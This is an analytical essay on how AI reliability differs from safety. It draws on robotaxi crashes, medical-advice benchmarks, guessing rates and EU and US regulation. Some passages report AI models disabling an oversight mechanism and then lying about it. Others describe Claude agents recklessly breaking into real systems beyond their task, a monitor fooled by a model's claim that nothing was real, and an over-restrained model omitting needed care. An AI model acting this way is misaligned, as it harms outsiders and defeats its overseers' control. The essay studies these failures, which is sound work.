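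A bigger limitation is that the scheme treats safety as a matter of how severe the consequences are when failures occur. Its metric is somewhat better than that, since an agent that solves a customer's problem without checking her identity still gets a violation. But the metric only covers rules that someone has already written. The airline's rules were about unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks and attempts to get round its policies. If one of those policies were itself harmful, an agent that enforced it would score perfectly.

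Rabanser and colleagues use terminology that invites the confusion Ladkin complained about, but they do not confuse reliability with safety. They warn that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent may still pursue goals its user never intended, and that nobody should treat a high score as sufficient for deployment. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a point close to Dobbe's in a 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", which begins by comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

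### Counting unsafe conduct as failure

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the traditional definition of reliability but counts many more things as failures. These include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools, even if the agent finishes its task, and correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning. If an agent notices it lacks evidence and asks a person for help, that counts as a success.

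They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's cycle of checking and acting, its conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. An agent that escapes from a test environment may involve all four. It gets out through a technical flaw, continues past the point where it should have stopped, and affects real systems without permission, and its escape shows that nobody was supervising the test properly. This analysis covers much more than a model's outputs. In another example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed.

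Under this broad definition, a reliable system is safe with respect to every kind of harm that somebody has classed as a failure. But a single figure can hide which failures happened, as with the two chemical plants. Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by recording severity and different types of failure. They also mention an experiment in which agents delegated work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks, so measuring only completion would have shown an improvement.

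Their method still requires someone to know which conduct is unsafe. They propose to identify it partly through *failure modes and effects analysis*, which lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. Khlaaf considers this technique unsuitable for AI because engineers developed it for hardware whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Pan and colleagues answer part of this objection by including interactions, permissions and organisations in the analysis. But an analyst who starts from failures can easily miss the delivery scheduler, which has no failures until somebody decides that causing drivers to speed is one. In STPA, the analyst makes that decision first, by starting from the crash and working backwards.

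### Misuse and unintended goals

However broadly one defines failure, two of the main concerns of AI safety research are hard to treat as problems of reliability. One is misuse. A fraudster who asks a language model for a convincing fake letter from a bank gets what he wants, and a more reliable model would help him defraud more people. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify malicious use separately from malfunctions. A developer could say that the model failed because it was supposed to refuse such requests, but the reason for designing it to refuse is the harm to the victims.

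The other is the pursuit of unintended goals. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It could still get around as well as before, but it had learned the wrong goal. Making the agent more consistent would only have taken it to the old place every time.

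In another experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. If reliability means achieving the assigned goal, disabling the mechanism may have made these models more reliable.

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, next to a section on reliability, because nobody intends an AI system to escape control. But they distinguish it from today's reliability problems, since a system would need to be much more capable than current ones to undermine oversight in the real world. An agent that kept losing track of its plans would do its job poorly and would also be less able to escape control.

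Ladkin's criticism therefore applies to particular definitions and slogans, and to anyone who offers a count of correct answers as proof of safety, but not to the field as a whole. Researchers who limit what an agent may do, or who test whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, are trying to prevent harm from systems that may be working very well.

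## What self-driving cars, medical AI and software agents show

Robotaxis, language models that give medical advice and AI agents that work alone for hours have been in use long enough to provide evidence about their safety. A reliability measure counts how often a system does its job, a risk measure combines the frequency of harm with its severity, and a harm measure records who got hurt and how.

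The three measures mostly give the same result for airliners. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that jet airliners had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. It also calls aircraft some of the most reliable systems ever built, and defines safety-critical systems as those whose failures or malfunctions can result in harm. That definition suits aircraft, but robotaxis have also endangered people by doing what their designers planned.

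### Robotaxis that followed their plans

Koopman and Widen describe a 2023 crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian before it stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and began a planned manoeuvre to pull over to the side of the road. The car dragged the pedestrian and stopped with the person pinned almost entirely under its rear.

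Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because other vehicles may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. The robotaxi might have passed a test of whether it could pull over after a collision. Losing track of the pedestrian was a failure only if somebody had required the car to keep track of people it had hit.

A crash count would also have missed the worst part, when the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. It would show one collision, started by another driver, whether the robotaxi stayed where it was or drove on. A risk measure that included severity would record a serious injury, but a single injury barely changes an average over millions of miles. A harm measure would separate the injuries caused by the two impacts from those caused by the dragging, which the car could have avoided by staying still.

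The company portrayed the accident as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that it is highly problematic for a car that has just hit a pedestrian to move without first locating them. A constraint such as "After hitting a person, do not move until you know where the person is" would have forbidden that movement, though it might need an exception for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

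Robotaxis have also caused trouble by stopping. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Some cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Lifts are made safe in the same way, but a car stopped in the road can block a fire engine.

Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose one in 20 of the 74 crews was on its way to somebody in mortal danger, and the delay raised that person's chance of dying by 2 percentage points. The expected number of extra deaths is then

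74 × 1/20 × 0.02 = 0.074

There would be about a 93 per cent chance of no extra deaths, even though the cars had put people at risk. If an extra death had occurred, doctors could hardly have proved that a crew arriving a minute earlier would have saved the patient. A harm measure that counts only proven injuries would record nothing here. Under Leveson's approach, a blocked fire engine would still be a hazard.

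The makers of another system programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour. This was dangerous and illegal, and it led to a safety recall in the United States. More reliable software would have rolled through the signs more consistently. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but they decide individually, whereas a programmer's decision affects every car that runs the software.

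In other accidents, better reliability would have helped. One robotaxi was following a bus with a joint in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half, so the car drove into the back of the bus.

| Incident | Reliability measure | Risk measure | Harm measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragged pedestrian | Pull-over carried out, but tracking lost | One severe injury among many miles | Extra injuries from the dragging |
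| Blocked emergency crews | Cars stopped as designed | Some added risk of death, but no crash to count | No proven injury |
| Rolling through stop signs | Software worked as programmed | Depends on who is crossing | Perhaps none before the recall |
| Collision with a bus | Tracking failed | One crash | Damage from the crash |

Koopman and Widen chose their examples to show gaps in the definitions of safety, and they acknowledge that human drivers make all of these mistakes too. Their 2024 list therefore doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, or how often robotaxis make these mistakes today.

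### What a crash rate leaves out

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise relied mainly on comparisons with human drivers to argue that their cars were safe. Engineers say automated cars have a *positive risk balance* if they do less harm overall than human drivers would. This is a measure of risk, and a much better guide to safety than how often a car completes its trips.

The comparison is difficult because the human drivers have to be driving in similar conditions. Suppose that drivers crash twice per million miles on easy streets and six times on hard ones, and do half their driving on each. Their overall rate is four crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that crashes exactly as often as they do on each kind of street, but drives 90 per cent of its miles on easy ones, has a rate of

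0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4

A self-driving car that drives mostly on safer streets or at safer times can seem 40 per cent safer than a human driver, even if it is no safer on any given street. Researchers can correct for this by comparing crash rates on the same streets at the same times of day. They also have to account for minor crashes that human drivers never report.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. If human drivers killed one person per 100 million miles, then by the 3/*n* rule a self-driving fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years. Crashes with minor injuries are more common, so comparing those takes much less time. But a low rate of minor injuries doesn't prove a low rate of deaths, since the two may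 have different causes.

An average also may not show whether cars stop one at a time or all together. In one mass stranding, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and robotaxis lost their connections, even on a street the concert did not use. If 100 cars are each stuck 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that ten or more are stuck at any moment is less than one in 10 million. If they all depend on the same network, all 100 may be stuck at once for 1 per cent of the time. Each car is 99 per cent reliable in both cases, but a city could cope with the first fleet far more easily, especially after an earthquake.

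Regulators sometimes find a problem by looking directly at harm. One investigation examined a driver-assistance system whose users kept hitting emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The system was eventually recalled because it could operate in conditions it was not designed for and did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention, not because of a specific fault that engineers could reproduce. In related crashes with stopped and crossing vehicles, the manufacturer said that the driver was supposed to avoid the collision, so by that standard the system had not failed even though people kept getting hurt.

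Fourteen crashes can't show whether people using the system hit emergency vehicles more often than other drivers do unless we also know how far they drove with it. The 74 incidents reported in San Francisco are similarly hard to interpret. Eleven took place around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also one of the city's busiest for emergency crews. Robotaxis may have interfered more often there only because there were more crews. Even so, residents would have borne more of the risk, which a citywide rate does not show.

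### Medical advice that leaves things out

A language model that gives medical advice can cause harm by recommending the wrong treatment (an error of commission) or by failing to recommend something the patient needs (an error of omission). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They used 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists.

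They first asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations for every case, and condensed the answers to 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, 4 to 6 meant its value was uncertain, and 9 meant that omitting it could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

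A patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue. A stronger answer recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker one recommended a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction. Because the weaker answer also included careful monitoring and a warning about the danger, a reader could easily mistake it for good advice.

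Wu and colleagues revised the study in 2026. They added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, and tested newer systems, including four clinical tools that search medical references before answering.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 | 24 |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best system | About 9% | 2.9% |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, worst system | About 22% | 24.6% |
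| The same, if the doctor does nothing | About 29% | 37% |
| Share of severe errors that were omissions | 76.6% | Over 80% |

The two versions are not directly comparable. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous between them, so changes in the scoring or the cases must explain the rise from 29 to 37 per cent. Within each version, though, every system had the potential for severe harm in fewer cases than doing nothing.

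The result also depends on whether one counts severe errors or the cases that contain them. In the first version, doing nothing produced 29 severe errors, while the two worst models produced about 40 each. Those models made several severe errors in some cases and none in many others. The number of cases matters more if one severe error is enough to ruin a patient's treatment, and the number of errors matters more if each one adds to the damage.

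The choice of default matters because so many of the errors are omissions. Richens and colleagues' formula defines harm as a loss compared with a default action. If the default is no treatment, a model that omits a vital test has only failed to help, and more than four-fifths of the severe errors in the 2026 version no longer count as harm. All the severe errors count if the default is what a competent specialist would recommend, which is the more natural choice for a patient whose doctor relies on the model as a specialist.

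In the first version, Wu and colleagues scored each model on restraint, meaning how well it avoided recommendations of uncertain value. Safety was highest at medium restraint. The most restrained model, OpenAI's o3 mini, recommended all the important actions in only 28 per cent of cases, the lowest share of any model. A hospital that penalised its assistant only for harmful recommendations would push it towards recommending too little.

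*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm through commission, much better than Mistral Large's 0.61, but 1.13 for harm through omission, worse than Mistral Large's 0.86. A Claude Opus model did best on omissions, but that result deserves some suspicion because Claude Opus also did the scoring.

Wu and colleagues also used language models to match answers to the doctors' ratings. Their system agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a jury of language models to judge harm directly, because doctors are too slow and expensive to rate everything. The jury also considers psychological harm, economic harm and harm to autonomy, whereas the doctors in NOHARM rated only medical harm. However, a jury can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong if all its models miss the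 same danger.

### Do good exam results mean less harm?

People often judge medical AI by how well it answers exam questions, which is close to measuring its reliability. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues calculated the correlation between these scores and a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

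The safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did well on these tests tended to be safer, but GPQA-Diamond accounted for only about 37 per cent of the differences in safety, and LMArena for about 41 per cent (the squares of the correlations).

Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no statistically significant correlation with safety. One possible reason is that most models now do very well on such questions. If every medical student scores between 90 and 95 per cent, their scores are little help in predicting who will be the safest doctor. Medical knowledge may still be essential to safety, but a hospital can't choose the safest model by its exam results.

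Higher accuracy may increase harm if it makes doctors less watchful. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 10 per cent of cases and doctors catch 80 per cent of these errors. Then 2 per cent of cases end with an uncaught error. If a better model makes such errors in only 4 per cent of cases, but doctors trust it so much that they catch only 40 per cent of them, the figure rises to 2.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call automation bias, but they did not measure its size.

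The revised study did test how doctors use a model. In it, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they had only ordinary references, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource they liked. Their plans were better with AI assistance. But many doctors made little use of the model, and those who consulted it often left out its good suggestions, which a test of the model alone would not have shown. If the doctors had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the results would have been better than either the doctors' plans or the model's.

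All these figures describe written advice, not injuries to patients. The cases were mostly complicated but not urgent, so they may not represent a hospital ward. The scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it, though a good doctor would order many of those tests anyway. Severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones, but Wu and colleagues chose this weight because it gave stable rankings, not because they judged a severe injury to be 24 times as bad. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the absolute percentages.

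### How often models guess

For AI models that answer factual questions, a common complaint is that they make things up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

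The company calls this the "hallucination rate", and it differs greatly among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate was 4 per cent, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model makes few mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best overall result, answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 per cent wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57 per cent. A model that knew much less but rarely guessed would have a lower rate, but it could still give more wrong answers.

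| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 200 |
| Wrong | 120 | 32 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 90 | 768 |
| Guessing rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong | 13% | 14% |

Definite answers from the two models are about equally trustworthy. The cautious model is better for users who would act on any answer, since it gives fewer wrong ones in total, while the other is better for users who check every answer and need as many right ones as possible.

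None of these numbers measures harm. The questions cover subjects including health, law and the humanities, and a wrong date in a history essay counts as much as a wrong fact about a drug. Estimating risk from the guessing rate would require knowing what people do with the answers. The rate also doesn't measure how a model behaves when it can act on outside systems, as models could in some of the most serious recent incidents.

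### When persistence does the damage

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September involved four Claude models and seven runs. In each run, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in what it had been told was a simulation, but it ended up breaking into real systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given. According to Anthropic, the two main problems were recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, and biased reasoning, in which models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

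Persistence is normally a virtue in an agent. A programmer who leaves one to fix a fault overnight doesn't want to find in the morning that it gave up at the first obstacle. But every further hour is another opportunity to do something harmful. Suppose an agent that can't solve its task has a 2 per cent chance of taking a harmful step in each hour. The chance that it takes at least one in *n* hours is

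P(harm) = 1 − 0.98^*n*

The chance of harm is about 18 per cent after 10 hours and 50 per cent after 34. An agent that gave up after one hour would have only a 2 per cent chance of doing harm, but it would score worse on reliability if the task could be solved in two hours.

The danger is greater when a task has no legitimate solution, because an agent can succeed only by going beyond its limits. Before release, Anthropic had not tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The instructions in all four incidents also didn't name the systems the models were allowed to attack. These incidents resemble the accidents in which software followed an incomplete requirement. But the incomplete instructions don't entirely excuse the models, since a careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company's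 system would stop and ask.

One model did stop when it identified its target as real. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the same run, and it usually continued the attack, so it had stopped partly by luck. Stopping is a safety function, like a lift's brake, so in this case safety depends on reliability.

In another incident, a model tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. The exercise lacked a safe state for the model to fail into. A button for giving up might have helped, though a reckless model wouldn't necessarily press it.

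A success rate would have revealed little of this, and an overall incident rate might have been reassuring. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents with six runs, or about one in 23,500, so 99.996 per cent of the transcripts were free of such incidents as far as that search could tell. But most of those runs probably never put a model in a comparable situation. The probability of harm is better divided in two:

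P(harm) = P(dangerous situation) × P(harm given dangerous situation)

Anthropic estimated the second factor by simulating the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. The figure was roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even a rate of 80 per cent adds little to the overall risk if such situations are very rare, but a company may make them much more common by giving its agents more access.

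The 30 per cent is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better with real systems. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation during the real incident. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

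Anthropic tried out a monitor that reads what models write while they work and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real, so the monitor and the model were not independent barriers. Other monitors, which can block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

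### Where reliability predicted harm

Reliability and safety sometimes improved together. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate was 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI normally uses, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

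Two models are too few to show that less guessing makes an agent respect its limits. OpenAI says the newer model benefited from years of research on several aspects of training, and that research may have improved each result separately. Also, by the 3/*n* rule, a result of zero in, for example, 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

Similarly, in the revised medical study, the clinical tools gave more consistent advice than general models when irrelevant details of a case changed, and several also did better overall. Consistency probably helps when the usual advice is good, because patients then don't miss a necessary test over an unimportant detail, but it would not help if the tool never recommended the test a patient needed.

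In all three settings, reliability was a useful guide to harm when the function protected people, such as tracking a bus, recommending a vital test or stopping at a real target. It was a poor guide when the function was to finish a manoeuvre or a task regardless of what happened to people. This was true both of the car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over and of the agent that worked for 34 hours and attacked outside systems.

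The evidence for this is uneven. Nobody has measured task success, severity of harm and exposure to dangerous situations for the same systems over the same period, so the strength of the relationship is unknown. The medical studies estimated potential harm, the driving examples came from a list of known problems, and Anthropic examined its own models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. Those transcripts could show how often models in similar situations stopped without hurting anyone, which can't be determined from a collection of incidents.

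## What the definitions change in law and company rules

Lawmakers have to attach duties to words such as "risk", "failure" and "safe" long before anyone has measured how closely reliability and safety go together. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, defines risk as engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). But a company doesn't have to estimate a probability to find out which parts of the Act it must obey, because lawmakers have already sorted AI systems into groups, mostly by what people use them for.

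The original proposal for the EU's AI Act distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. For limited risks, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are subject to separate rules based on their capabilities.

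Sorting AI programs this way lets an employer look up its duties even if nobody knows how often a hiring program will treat someone unfairly. But it puts carefully built and carelessly built hiring programs in the same group.

### Parts that protect people and parts that endanger them

For AI inside products such as lifts and toys, the sorting depends on the term *safety component*. An AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU law requires a third party to assess the product. It counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also counts if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include these examples:

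| AI component | Purpose | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Prevent injury | The robot may hit someone | Yes, by purpose |
| Combustion control in a gas appliance | Save energy | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, by failure |
| Lane assistance in a car | Improve the user's experience | Collision | Yes, by failure |
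| Program that schedules heating | Save energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertain | Nothing dangerous | No |

The purpose test depends on what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising. The failure test depends on how the product behaves, so a boiler maker can't escape the rules by calling its AI an energy saver if a fault could fill a house with carbon monoxide.

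In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition because lawmakers thought the old wording might make too many systems high-risk. The new wording excludes components used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger "health and safety". That exception does not mention property, but the definition still does, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An efficiency program whose failure could only burn down an empty warehouse therefore seems both to meet the definition and to fall under the exclusion, though the fire would plainly count as harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51.

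### Harm without a failure

Neither test clearly covers a component that harms people by working. For example, a toy's AI may keep a child playing for so long that she loses sleep and becomes ill. The AI isn't there to protect her, and if it failed she would only get bored and go to bed, so it is not a safety component.

Such cases are probably rare, since most components that can hurt people when they work can also hurt people when they malfunction. The European Commission also interprets "failure" broadly, to include incorrect outputs. One of its examples is an AI system that decides where to spray chemicals on farmland. The system is meant to use chemicals efficiently, but it may count as a safety component because it might not adequately account for people nearby. If its designers never required it to detect people, spraying a farm worker would not be a failure in the usual engineering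 sense, so the Commission seems to judge the system by what it ought to do.

The gap matters less for high-risk systems. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to look for foreseeable risks from both intended use and predictable misuse. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall, which closes the loophole that Koopman and Widen found in carmakers' practice. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health or safety, the authorities must make the company deal with that risk. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths that a system caused without malfunctioning.

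The hospital's dosing assistant would probably be a medical device in its own right, so nobody would need to show that it was a safety component. Articles 9 and 82 would then cover the standard dose it proposes for a patient with weak kidneys, even though nothing failed. These articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not cover the toy, though other product law might.

### What applies in December 2026

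No one has to meet these duties yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2027 and 2028. The dates below come from the amended Act and from *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Heuking.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, including labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with labelling by 2 December for generators already on the market |
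| New bans on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities companies would need were not ready.

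Even after 2028, a company may keep selling a high-risk product that it first sold before the deadline, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) This exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but it may also discourage improvements, because a manufacturer that redesigns its product to remove a hazard could become subject to all the duties.

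### How companies accept systemic risk

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly the large-scale harms that such models make possible. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

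The company must say in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and justify its choices. It may go ahead only if it judges every systemic risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

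Suppose a company treats the risk of cyberattacks as unacceptable once a model can complete 50 of 100 test attacks, and subtracts a margin of 10. The working limit is then 40, so a model passes if it completes 35. The company has declared a risk acceptable without estimating how many attacks will happen or how much damage they will do. Companies may include such estimates, but they don't have to. This is understandable because nobody has a good way to make them, but a capability limit is only a stand-in for a limit on risk. If the number of users grows tenfold, the expected harm may grow with it while the model's score stays at 35.

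The code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This helps prevent the people who want to release a model from being the only ones who check it, but it gives none of the four roles to the people who would suffer the harm.

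*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that such company frameworks, and the laws based on them, provide security and not safety. Safety, as ISO/IEC define it, depends on the risk society tolerates from a whole system. Security means enforcing a policy that its owner wrote, often around a single component. Singhal writes that a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe if people don't shoot each other. Developers set the limits for their own models and check whether the models stay within them, so they decide which risks everyone else must bear.

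This criticism is fair about the choice of limits but less fair to the EU system as a whole, because the Commission's AI Office can demand information, reject a company's reasoning and seek fines. Singhal also grants that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can reduce real harm. Still, an office that can object to a limit has less influence than one that sets it, particularly if only the company has the test results.

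### Unreasonable risk and trustworthy AI in the United States

Nolte and colleagues note that European authorities approve a type of car before its maker may sell it, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, then looks for defects. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident. Because the definition covers design, the regulator can act against a car that works as intended, such as the one programmed to roll through stop signs.

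The regulator doesn't have to find the cause of a problem. In 1975, a federal appeals court considered truck wheels that had broken, often after owners overloaded their trucks. General Motors blamed the owners, but the court held that a significant number of failures could show a defect, even if the government could not explain them and even if they resulted from foreseeable abuse. How many failures are significant depends on the facts, including how dangerous they are, so a few broken steering columns may be enough even though the same number of broken radios would not be.

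This approach suits AI in some ways, since engineers often can't explain why a neural network did something. A regulator who repeatedly sees the same kind of crash can demand a remedy without understanding the network. But the pattern emerges only after people have been in accidents or near-accidents. The approach therefore works best for frequent, limited harm, and it gives no protection against a catastrophe that happens only once.

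The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates reliability from safety in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST defines reliability in the usual engineering way. It defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Such a state is nearly what Leveson calls a hazard, so an organisation could apply this definition without calculating any risk.

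In the rest of the framework, NIST treats safety as a matter of managing risk and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It also presents validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A lift that keeps breaking down but never hurts anyone would be safe in NIST's sense but not trustworthy. This ordering makes sense for trust, since people want a lift that works. But a hurried reader might conclude that reliability comes before safety, even though NIST treats risks of serious injury or death as the most urgent.

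### Who may accept a risk in defence

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that loose definitions of safety have already weakened people's protection against military AI. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found technological risk analysis. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which is work for experts, from deciding how much of it to bear, which in a democracy is up to society.

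Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One simply adds up expected harm, so a person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people each disabled for a day. The other treats the one person's loss as greater. He thought that autocratic and military organisations pay too much attention to total losses, and that democracies combine both views.

In traditional safety engineering, the limit on risk is set before the evidence is gathered. Suppose a fault in a plant would kill somebody once in 10 years without protection, and society tolerates one such death in 5,000 years. The protection must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail no more than once in 500 demands. This corresponds to safety integrity level 2, which covers risk reduction factors from 100 to 1,000. Engineers then write a safety case to show that the protection meets this target.

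Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described a robustness target that would be "set based on a safety case". No public body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, so developers use general tests of capability or alignment instead. Officials who see the familiar term "safety case" may assume that a system meets military standards when it doesn't. Since developers and some AI safety organisations present AI as an arms race with China, they can justify accepting more danger to soldiers and civilians.

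Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Task Force Lima, a US defence project for evaluating generative AI. It tested general capabilities, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They contrast this with aviation, where inspectors certify a particular aircraft design under particular rules rather than "vehicles" in general. They also cite the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

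The best reply is that capability tests serve a different purpose. A developer can't analyse every use of a general model before releasing it, but can check whether it helps people build weapons or evades its overseers. That check is useful before anyone knows where the model will operate, provided that the military also assesses each particular use. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, still has its own thresholds for acceptable risk, which a company's new definition doesn't change. Khlaaf and Myers West also don't identify a weapon that hurt someone after the military approved it under a weaker threshold. Many people in AI safety want to slow development down, so it is unfair to treat the whole field as a lobby for faster adoption.

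Starr's own work also mixed measuring risk with judging how much to accept, since he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he published the figure, so others could dispute it. Khlaaf and Myers West have good reason to ask for the same openness about military AI, where company and military secrecy can together hide the limit from the public. Their complaint is compatible with the idea of acceptable risk. They quote the ISO/IEC definition with approval and mainly object to who decides which risks are acceptable.

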